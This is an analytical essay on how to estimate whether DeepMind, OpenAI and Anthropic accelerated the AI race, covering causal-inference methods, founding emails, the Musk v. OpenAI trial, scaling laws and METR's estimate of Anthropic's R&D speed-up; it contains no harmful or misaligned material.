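| Test | Chance of evidence if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Probability if evidence is found | Probability if it is not |
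|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

The least certain number in this calculation is the chance of finding such an email even if the claim is false. Executives mention rivals to win arguments about budgets and deadlines that they would have started without those rivals. If that chance is 10% instead of 1%, finding the email raises the probability that the claim is true to only 67%. Public emails also tend to come from lawsuits, where each side picks the ones that help it.

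Process tracing is also much better at showing that one lab's release helped speed up another's than at measuring by how much. If lab B moved a launch from June to March because of lab A's release, but B's launches usually slip by two months, the model would otherwise have come out in August, so A's release sped it up by five months rather than three. And if lab C released something just as alarming a week after A, B would probably have hurried even without A's release.

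### Event studies and synthetic controls

Economists prefer to compare a case with similar cases that the cause did not touch. The simplest version is the event study, which in finance takes a company's past share prices and estimates how its return normally moves with the market. The abnormal return on a given day is

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

where R is the company's actual return, Rₘ is the market's return, and α and β come from the period before the event. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days gives the estimated effect.

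The analyst has to know when the news reached investors. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia rose over the first three trading days after DeepSeek released R1, then fell 17% on 27 January, a week after the release. An analyst who looked only at the first three days would have concluded that investors welcomed R1 or ignored it. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, which may have little to do with how fast research progresses.

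Labs release too few major models for release dates to show whether a rival's launch sped them up. A lab might have released six major models before the launch and two after it. If the gap between releases falls from eight months to five, the rival may have caused the change, but so might a new data centre or a shift in which releases people call major.

A synthetic control builds the missing comparison case out of several real ones. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used the method in 2010 to study a tobacco control programme that California began in 1989. No single state resembled California closely enough, so they took a weighted average of other states. The weights were zero or more, added up to 1, and made the average match California's cigarette sales and related characteristics before the programme. If wⱼ is the weight on state j and Y is cigarette sales per person,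 the estimated effect in year t is

effect = Y(California, t) − Σ wⱼ Y(j, t)

By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes each per year than the synthetic California. The economists then repeated the analysis for each of the 38 comparison states, as if that state had adopted the programme instead. None had as large a gap relative to the mismatch with its own synthetic version before the programme. If the programme had made no difference, California would have had a 1 in 39 chance of ranking first.

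A synthetic control needs comparison groups that were not affected by the event being studied. AI is a single global industry in which the same investors, chip suppliers and researchers deal with all the leading labs, and everyone hears of an important release within hours. A synthetic control for AI investment would therefore have to use other industries, such as biotechnology, but these compete with AI for money. Suppose a release moves $2 billion from biotechnology into AI. AI investment rises by $2 billion and biotechnology investment falls by $2 billion, so the estimated effect would be $4 billion, twice the true one.

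The methods work better on smaller questions. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline, while neighbouring countries kept it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered as people found ways round the block. That is decent evidence about what ChatGPT did for its users. It can't show whether ChatGPT sped up the next generation of models, because Italy and the other countries got those models from the same few companies.

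### Rules for invented histories

Historians have always worked with single cases. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin collected standards for distinguishing disciplined counterfactuals from idle speculation. A counterfactual should specify clearly what changes and what supposedly results. It should alter as little of the known past as possible and fit established theory and statistical patterns. The principles linking the change to the result should be consistent with each other and with the change, and they should have implications that can be tested elsewhere.

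These rules make a difference when applied to an argument such as "without OpenAI, Google would have kept its language models in the laboratory for years". One could remove OpenAI by imagining that Musk and Altman quarrelled over money in the autumn of 2015. One could also imagine a Silicon Valley in which nobody worried about Google's lead, but that would change far more besides OpenAI.

One of the critic's linking principles might be that researchers go wherever they find the best pay and the most computing power. A critic who uses this principle to explain OpenAI's success must also apply it to the world without OpenAI. In that world, many of OpenAI's researchers would have been at Google, perhaps pushing it to release something. The argument also assumes that large companies hold back risky products until a start-up forces them to act, and anyone can check that against the history of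 self-driving cars or online video.

The standards rule out bad stories but don't show which of the good ones is best. A long story can be unlikely even when each step is plausible. If each of five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. The preference for small changes will also lead people to spend more time on founders and meetings than on chip prices, whichever mattered more. This is because a missed meeting requires changing much less of history than a world where computer chips stopped getting cheaper in 2010. Anyone who knows how things turned out is also open to hindsight bias.

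### A prior from headcount

Before looking at any particular case, an evaluator can estimate how much safety research in general speeds up AI progress. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, argued that this side effect should be a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they are not trying to speed it up, and each additional person working at the same time adds less.

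Suppose, to use invented numbers, that safety researchers are 3% of the field and each contributes one-fifth as much to capability as other researchers do. Together they would account for about 0.6% of progress, or roughly two days of progress a year. If progress grows only with the square root of total effort, removing them would slow progress by about one day a year.

The usual reply is that research impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few results account for most of the progress. Suppose the field completes 1,000 projects a year and ten of them produce all the gains, each worth about five weeks. On the same assumptions as before, safety researchers still contribute an average of two days a year, but they contribute nothing in most years and five weeks in a few. Their chance of producing at least one of the big results over a decade is about 46%.

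So heavy tails don't change the average, but they make it a bad guide to any single case, especially one that people picked because it looked important. People argue about RLHF, which became famous partly because it was useful, and not about the hundreds of safety papers that engineers ignored. Christiano accepts that the details of a case can overturn the prior, and for RLHF the estimate should depend mostly on those details. For a new safety project with no special connection to products, the headcount is a sensible place to start.

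The assumption about average productivity can also be challenged. Some safety researchers work inside frontier labs, with access to the largest models and the engineers who train them, and may well contribute more per person than a typical academic. Headcount is also becoming a worse measure because AI can do some research without people. Claude's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis took 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) and no human input, so a share of computing power may soon be more informative than a share of staff.

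### Forecasts recorded in advance

A forecast written before the event is at least free of hindsight. If forecasters expected a milestone in 2025 and a lab reached it in 2022, the difference looks like three years of acceleration.

Almost exactly this happened with MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems for testing AI. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score that any model would reach. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022. The forecasters had underestimated the whole field, so few people would conclude that Google brought mathematical AI forward by three years. The forecasters also assumed that Google would exist, so they weren't predicting what would happen without it.

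A better design is to ask forecasters for two forecasts, such as the date of a milestone if a company gets its funding and the date if it doesn't. Only one can be checked, because the company will either get the funding or not. Even if both forecasts are accurate, the gap between them can exaggerate the company's effect. A company is more likely to miss out on funding when investors are losing interest in AI altogether, and the second date will be later partly for that reason. A funder could remove this distortion by drawing lots among equally promising applicants and asking for forecasts that depend on the draw, though major AI labs are unlikely to be funded this way.

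Old forecasts are more useful for judging blame, since they record what people could have foreseen.

| Method | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Dates of both discoveries and proof that the groups were separate | A shared cause, such as the same AI model, lies behind both |
| Replication lag | Release dates and a measure of what counts as a match | The follower learned from the leader, so the lag is too short |
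| Process tracing | Internal records, emails and testimony | Selective records, which may prove contribution but not its size |
| Event study | A series of prices, investments or releases, and the date the news arrived | Wrong window, too few releases, or other news at the same time |
| Synthetic control | Similar cases that the event did not affect | The event affected every plausible comparison case |
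| Rules for invented histories | Detailed knowledge of the period | Several incompatible stories pass all the rules |
| Headcount prior | Size of each group and its relative productivity | One exceptional result outweighs the average |
| Recorded forecasts | Dated predictions, ideally for both alternatives | Forecasters' general errors look like one lab's effect |

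## Whether DeepMind and OpenAI sped up the race

People who blame the safety movement for the AI race usually describe a chain of events. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, whose money kept the company going until Google bought it. Fear of Google led to the founding of OpenAI, and OpenAI's GPT-3 prompted other labs to build huge language models. If any of these events would have happened without the one before it, the movement can't be blamed for that event or the ones that followed.

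### DeepMind's first money

In August 2010, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI that Yudkowsky's institute ran with Thiel's support. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, according to the New York Times journalist Cade Metz. Thiel's venture capital firm then invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind and became its first major backer.

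Hassabis and Legg would probably have met Thiel without the introduction. They were already at the party, and by Metz's account they had come to the conference hoping to meet him. It is harder to say what they would have done without the institute and its conference. Few investors in 2010 would fund a company that aimed at human-level AI, and Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously.

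Even so, the delay would probably have been limited. In the autumn of 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. Within months Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind were bidding for the researchers' new company, which Google bought for $44 million. Founders whom investors had turned away in 2010 could probably have raised money by 2013, if they hadn't given up. Thiel's investment may therefore have brought DeepMind forward by up to three years. It sped up the field by much less, because DeepMind contributed nothing to the Toronto result.

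### Google's purchase

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million, according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. The sale gave DeepMind computing power that few start-ups could have afforded. In a July 2017 email, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs (chips used to train neural networks) from Google Brain for its Go-playing program AlphaGo. OpenAI had 600 at the time. In 2019 Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

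Facebook had also approached DeepMind, and Elon Musk tried to put together a rival bid because he didn't want Google to control the technology. Without the sale to Google, DeepMind would probably have found another rich owner, and Google would still have had Google Brain and the Toronto researchers. The purchase probably affected who led AI research more than how fast it advanced. Before 2020, DeepMind was best known for its work on games and protein structure, and it contributed little to the large language models that now dominate the field. It may have affected the race most by frightening the people who went on to found OpenAI.

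### The email of 25 May 2015

Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk on 25 May 2015 to propose a "Manhattan Project for AI". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from court documents. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He hoped to recruit many of the world's top 50 or so researchers. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

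The email is unusually good evidence of motive because Altman wrote it privately, nine years before the lawsuit that made it public. But its argument covers only whether AI will arrive and who will build it. Even if Altman was right that nobody can stop AI, OpenAI could still have brought it forward by years. In the email, Altman didn't estimate when Google would have succeeded or consider whether a new competitor would make Google hurry.

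It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have existed without DeepMind. Altman's stated worry was Google, which would have been a formidable AI company anyway. Musk was more worried about DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later testified that Musk once opened a dinner by asking, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" DeepMind's existence therefore probably mattered more to Musk's decision to fund OpenAI than to Altman's idea of starting it. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) treats the two fears as one, describing a desire to develop human-level AI before Google and Hassabis.

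The probabilities multiply along the chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 30% chance that DeepMind would have failed without Thiel's money, a 40% chance that OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, and a 60% chance that nobody else would have built a model like GPT-3 by the end of 2021. The chance that Thiel's money made the difference to GPT-3 by this route is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 7%. Yudkowsky may have influenced OpenAI's founders in other ways, but a critic has to argue for those separately.

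### Competing for people, ideas and chips

OpenAI hired its first employees from the small group of researchers whom the big companies also wanted. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a February 2016 message in which Brockman listed what competitors were paying. One of OpenAI's founding researchers had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, and another had an offer of $250,000 from DeepMind. Without OpenAI, most of these people would presumably have done AI research at a larger company with more chips. Much of OpenAI's early output therefore replaced work they would have done elsewhere.

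OpenAI added to the competition for staff. On the day it launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later Musk told Brockman to go higher, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Higher pay can draw more people into a field. But by Brockman's figures, Google and Facebook were already paying some researchers two or three times as much as OpenAI, so OpenAI did not start the bidding war.

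OpenAI also published its methods, and rivals used them. Hassabis warned Musk in January 2016 that releasing AI openly could be very dangerous. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the moment, partly because it helped recruitment. In July 2017 he reported that DeepMind had used an OpenAI algorithm to teach simulated figures to run and jump. This proves that OpenAI contributed to DeepMind's work, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI sped up the race, because the algorithm simplified a method that one of OpenAI's founders had already published at Berkeley.

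The emails also help show whether Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant sped OpenAI up. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost $12 million plus $5–6 million to run them for a year. The grant paid $10 million a year for three years, so it could have covered more than half of the first year's bill. But the day after Sutskever set out the plan, Brockman reported that Musk had told them to do whatever they needed to about GPUs, so Musk would probably have paid without the grant. After he left the board in February 2018, the grant money was harder to replace.

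Musk insisted on a $1 billion figure in the launch announcement because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's spending, and he promised to cover any shortfall. He eventually gave about $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI has written that by early 2017 it had realised it would need billions of dollars for computing.

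### What the trial added

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Most of the evidence it added concerns motive. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, then an adviser to OpenAI, pleaded with Musk to find a way to slow Hassabis down, saying that otherwise there was "a very low probability of a good future". Musk doubted that he could. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* also quotes an undated note about "race dynamics" with DeepMind and Google Brain, containing the words "gotta get there first". The magazine credits the note to Altman, but its authorship is uncertain.

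In late 2018, seventeen months before GPT-3, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He was a bitter former board member by then, but his estimate still helps in judging blame because it suggests that even a founder didn't foresee OpenAI leading the race.

Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page once called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). He also testified that only he could get Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to pick up the phone, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. The emails show that Microsoft had its own reasons to deal with OpenAI. In September 2016 it offered $60 million worth of computing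 for $10 million, and in return it wanted OpenAI to promote its cloud service. Musk's connections may have helped OpenAI reach Nadella, but Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google, and somebody else might have reached him eventually.

Both sides also had reasons to stress the threat from Google at the trial. The threat made Musk's donations look public-spirited, and OpenAI's lawyers used it to justify turning to investors. Their agreement about the threat is therefore weaker evidence than the emails from 2015 and 2016, which none of them wrote for a jury.

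Musk's lawyers paid the computer scientist Stuart Russell $5,000 an hour as an expert witness. He described a "winner take all" struggle that itself endangered humanity, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. PC Gamer reported his testimony that developers, including at Google DeepMind, had worried they were in a race they couldn't pull out of. This supports the claim that developers were racing, but it can't show how fast DeepMind would have moved without OpenAI.

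On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict form covered only the time limit, as The Decoder (2026) reported, so the jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk announced an appeal. A ruling in his favour wouldn't settle the counterfactual either, because whether OpenAI broke its promises is a separate question from whether it sped up AI. Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers at the outset that the trial was not about AI's safety risks.

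### Scaling laws and GPT-3

If OpenAI brought powerful AI forward, it most likely did so by making language models much bigger. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. For models with enough data and training, they found that

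L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N is roughly the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. A model with a loss of 2.0 gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^−2.0, about 14%. A model ten times larger would have a loss of about 1.68, which raises that probability to about 19%.

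The loss fell similarly with more data (an exponent of 0.095) and more computation (0.050), and some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The gains from each tenfold increase look modest but were predictable. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger model could now estimate beforehand how much better it would predict text, though not which new abilities it would have.

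OpenAI announced GPT-3 four months later. It had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and 17 billion for the largest comparable model before it. Its training took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations on 300 billion tokens of text. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training. It scored 86.4% on a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The previous record was 68%.

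Outsiders estimated that training GPT-3 would have cost about $4.6 million at the cloud prices of the time, which Google, Microsoft and Facebook could easily have afforded. Researchers at Baidu had already published similar power laws relating performance to scale for translation, speech and images in 2017. The other companies lacked a leader who was willing to commit a supercomputer on the strength of those results.

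### The safety team's part in scaling

Dario Amodei was one of those people at OpenAI. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company published, he said that the whole reason for scaling the models up was that smaller ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Chris Olah added, and Amodei agreed, that the scaling work took place within the safety team Amodei had started, partly because the team thought forecasting AI trends would make people take it and its concerns seriously.

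By then both men had something to gain by giving a safety motive for what they had done. But Amodei had told the journalist Karen Hao much the same in 2019, and her book *Empire of AI* (2025) quotes him as wanting "a language model that humans can give feedback on". He said this before GPT-3 and before he had a rival company to defend, so the motive was probably real, but it has no bearing on the size of the effect.

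Paul Christiano worked with this group and helped invent RLHF. In a 2023 essay defending research on that method, he said the best argument for harm is that safety-motivated people trained large language models. He had little to gain from conceding this about his former colleagues.

Others at OpenAI wanted to scale too. Alec Radford had built the first GPT model outside the safety team, Sutskever had long believed in larger networks, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. But according to Hao, Amodei was the one who insisted on using all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Many of the lab's researchers doubted that this would work, and some argued for growing the models more gradually. Without Amodei, OpenAI would probably still have built a model of GPT-3's size, but perhaps in two or three steps.

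The safety team's work may also have helped OpenAI raise the money for that computer. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Hao reports that Bill Gates had been the last holdout until April, when researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 that could summarise documents and answer some questions.

### Whether somebody else would have built it

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers invented in 2017. Other companies were already making transformers larger before GPT-3 came out. Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, Google reached 11 billion in October, and Microsoft reached 17 billion in February 2020. The record outside OpenAI was doubling about every six months. At that pace, it would have reached GPT-3's size of 175 billion parameters in the autumn of 2021, about 16 months after GPT-3.

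This is a crude estimate from three models. Nvidia had copied the design of GPT-2, so without OpenAI the trend might have started later. But one of the big companies might have made its own sudden jump.

The models that came after GPT-3 give some idea of how much it influenced others. The sparse models in the table use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their size is misleading.

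| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Relation to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 billion, sparse | Too soon to be a reaction |
| Switch Transformer | Google | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion, sparse | Continued Google's work on sparse models |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 billion | A Chinese model along the same lines |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion | A Korean counterpart |
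| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | A direct commercial competitor |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | Continued both companies' earlier models |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | Partly a reaction |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | Mixed |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | An attempt to reproduce it |
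| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | An open alternative |

Half of these models were clearly reactions to GPT-3, but they mostly matched it without surpassing it, and Meta's came two years later. The models that advanced the frontier most came from DeepMind, Google, and Microsoft with Nvidia, which had all been training transformers before GPT-3.

DeepMind is the best documented case of influence. It trained Gopher in November and December 2020, half a year after GPT-3, and kept it private for another year. Hao reports that GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into this line of research. She adds that Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI's safety team in 2019, had already circulated a memo in favour of scaling. The six-month replication lag understates OpenAI's lead, because DeepMind had both GPT-3's example and Irving's arguments.

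Hao concludes that no other company would have invested so much in scaling before ChatGPT showed that the investment could pay. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion without explaining exactly what the product would be for. Google's research head, Jeff Dean, urged colleagues to pool their computing for one giant model, but by her account the company's leaders held back until ChatGPT alarmed them.

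She may be right about the sums, but Google was already training giant models before ChatGPT came out. PaLM, which it published more than seven months earlier, took about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had also argued inside Google that language models would become enormously important. He left in 2021 after the company declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. Google was evidently much more reluctant to release such systems than to build them. Without OpenAI, some of its researchers might also have been at Google. Sutskever and Amodei had both worked there, and either could have argued for scaling there, with access to even more chips.

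OpenAI's publications also sent competitors in a partly wrong direction. Kaplan and his colleagues had concluded that extra computation should go mostly into larger models and much less into more data. DeepMind showed in March 2022 that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, but trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher with about the same amount of computation. By then, the Kaplan paper had encouraged several labs to scale up, and its advice had led them to waste some of their money on models that were too big for their data.

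The pre-existing trend and Gopher suggest that OpenAI brought forward a model of GPT-3's size by 6 to 18 months, possibly more if rivals would have stayed as hesitant as Hao believes. But this estimate covers only one milestone in 2020, and the speedup would have faded as Google and others caught up unless GPT-3 also permanently increased the money or talent going into AI. GPT-3 did attract some of both, but $10 billion of the $13 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 came after ChatGPT.

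### What safety experts say about the labs

Some people in the safety movement think its support for these companies is a mistake. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, which covered, among other things, what the movement had got wrong. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Three complained that the movement was too close to the companies, where many safety researchers work and may have an interest in their employer's success. One interviewee, Daniel Filan, compared the situation to finding that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

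Another interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because releasing ChatGPT widely gave the world experience with AI and made policymakers pay attention.

The count of five out of 17 includes only people who raised the point, and not every interview covered it, so the other 12 didn't necessarily approve of the labs. The sample was also unrepresentative. Everyone in it took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, and nobody came from Yudkowsky's institute, which might have supplied harsher critics. The interviews are decent evidence that regret about the labs was common among safety researchers by 2023, but poor evidence of how many months the labs sped up AI development by, because the interviewees judged whether the companies had been good for the world without specifying who would have led AI in their place.

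## Whether Anthropic made its rivals move faster

By the time Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, GPT-3 existed and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were training very large models, so Anthropic can't have started the race to scale. Critics accuse it of making the other labs move faster by adding one more competitor at the frontier. Whether it did depends heavily on what the seven founders would otherwise have done.

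### What the founders might have done instead

If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been one fewer frontier lab, and OpenAI would have kept several of the people who trained GPT-3, including Tom Brown, the first author on its paper. OpenAI might have built GPT-4 sooner, but it would have had less reason to hurry afterwards without a close competitor. However, the founders had so little trust in OpenAI's leaders that they might have spent the next few years fighting with them over releases, which could have slowed OpenAI down.

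Anthropic's founders could also have gone to Google, which had more chips than anyone. There would again have been one fewer lab, but OpenAI would have faced a stronger Google. Compared with either baseline, Anthropic could have sped up the field or slowed it down.

A third possibility is that the founders start a safety lab that trains no frontier models. Paul Christiano did roughly this when he left OpenAI at about the same time and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. In this case OpenAI still loses the founders, but nobody builds Claude, and the remaining labs have one fewer competitor. This is the fairest baseline for judging the charge that Anthropic sped up the race, because it changes only the decision that critics object to. If the founders had instead left AI altogether, which seems unlikely after they had spent years on it, the competition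 would have looked much the same as in this case, with less safety research.

Even assuming that there would have been one lab fewer without Anthropic may favor the critics too much. xAI, Mistral and Inflection had all found investors by the end of 2023, and some of Anthropic's money would probably have gone to start-ups like them. Amazon and Google, which had together committed more than $10 billion to Anthropic by early 2025, might have spent more on their own models. But few start-ups could have hired as well as Anthropic did, partly because many researchers wanted to work somewhere that took the dangers of AI seriously.

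### From holding Claude back to leading the frontier

Amodei said on a podcast in 2022 that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead or trying to build models that are way bigger" than those of other organisations. He said it should build what it needed for safety research, on models reasonably close to the best (quoted in rahulxyz, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*).

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers only when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. One LessWrong reader pointed out that a narrower gap implies some gap remained, so Claude may have been slightly ahead of public models even then.

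The change became obvious on 4 March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and described its largest version, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Anthropic has presented most of its big releases since then as the best at something, usually programming.

Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team, describes three stages in the company's approach to capabilities research. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do it at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see it as desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Zarkesh saw only the last stage from the inside, but the public record fits the account of the earlier two. In February 2026 the company also dropped its commitment to pause alone under certain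 conditions.

Amodei (2026) changed his tone again in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models within weeks, which rahulxyz takes as proof that the labs don't mean it. The companies had presumably trained those models before the essay appeared, so later training decisions are a better test. Amodei disclosed one such decision in a new essay on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the same essay, Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which Lifland (2026) disputes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

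### What Anthropic's leaders promised

Some early supporters believe that Claude 3 broke a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic's first round, believed after talking with Amodei that the company had committed not to advance the frontier. Nishad Singh, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another early investor, reportedly had the same impression. The writer Gwern Branwen recalls a long talk with Amodei in October 2022. By his account, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only its second-best models to the public, and would wait for someone else to release a better model before catching up.

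All of this is recollection, but similar recollections from three people are harder to dismiss than one person's. Some Anthropic employees have since said that it was what the company was generally trying to do at the time, not an explicit commitment.

The documents are vaguer. *Core Views* says that Anthropic generally doesn't publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it aims to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities. It doesn't promise to release only second-best models. But a pitch to investors, which TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Branwen has argued that the two positions are compatible, because a lab could keep a large lead in private while selling something weaker. That is possible, but it would be an odd plan to offer investors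 who wanted to make money. Start-ups also commonly exaggerate to investors.

So there is good evidence that Amodei left several people with a belief that later turned out to be wrong, but much weaker evidence of a formal promise. The dispute affects how far to trust the company's new promises about pacing. It has little bearing on acceleration, because Claude 3 had the same effect on OpenAI whether or not its release broke a promise to Moskovitz.

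### Pushing the frontier itself

In a November 2026 letter, Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by pushing the frontier, helping China through distillation, and pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. Each of these would leave different evidence.

Confirming that Anthropic pushed the frontier requires a capability that it reached first and a good estimate of when the next lab would have reached it independently. Computer use, Zarkesh's first project at the company, is an example. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic became the first of the leading labs to release a model that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Google showed a similar system for web browsers 50 days later, and OpenAI released one 93 days after Anthropic did. Both rivals could learn from Anthropic's demonstration, so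 they might have taken longer without it. But the press had reported that OpenAI was working on such a system in February 2024, eight months before Anthropic's release. It is plausible that Anthropic sped up this one capability by a few months, but not by a year.

The best measurement of Anthropic's overall speed comes from METR, whose staff worked inside the company from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

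The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the information could accelerate other developers, so it evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't.

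None of these figures is an estimate of Anthropic's effect on the field. Suppose a rival's best model scores 100 and improves by 10 points a month. Anthropic's scores 80, and Anthropic doubles its pace from 10 points a month to 20. For the first two months the rival still has the best model, so the frontier moves no faster than before. After five months, Anthropic is at 180 and the rival is at 150. Without Anthropic the frontier would be at 150, three months behind at the rival's pace. Anthropic's direct effect on the frontier is therefore the size of its lead, or zero when another lab is ahead.

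Leads in AI are short. Amodei writes in his second essay, excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a critic of the company's plans, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than one month. If those judgements are right, removing Anthropic's models today would set the frontier back by a few months at most.

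METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Rivals with similar models can presumably get a similar boost, and Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as beginning across the industry.

This limit holds only if the other labs would have moved at the same speed without Anthropic. Zarkesh's other two channels are reasons to doubt that assumption.

### Distillation by Chinese developers

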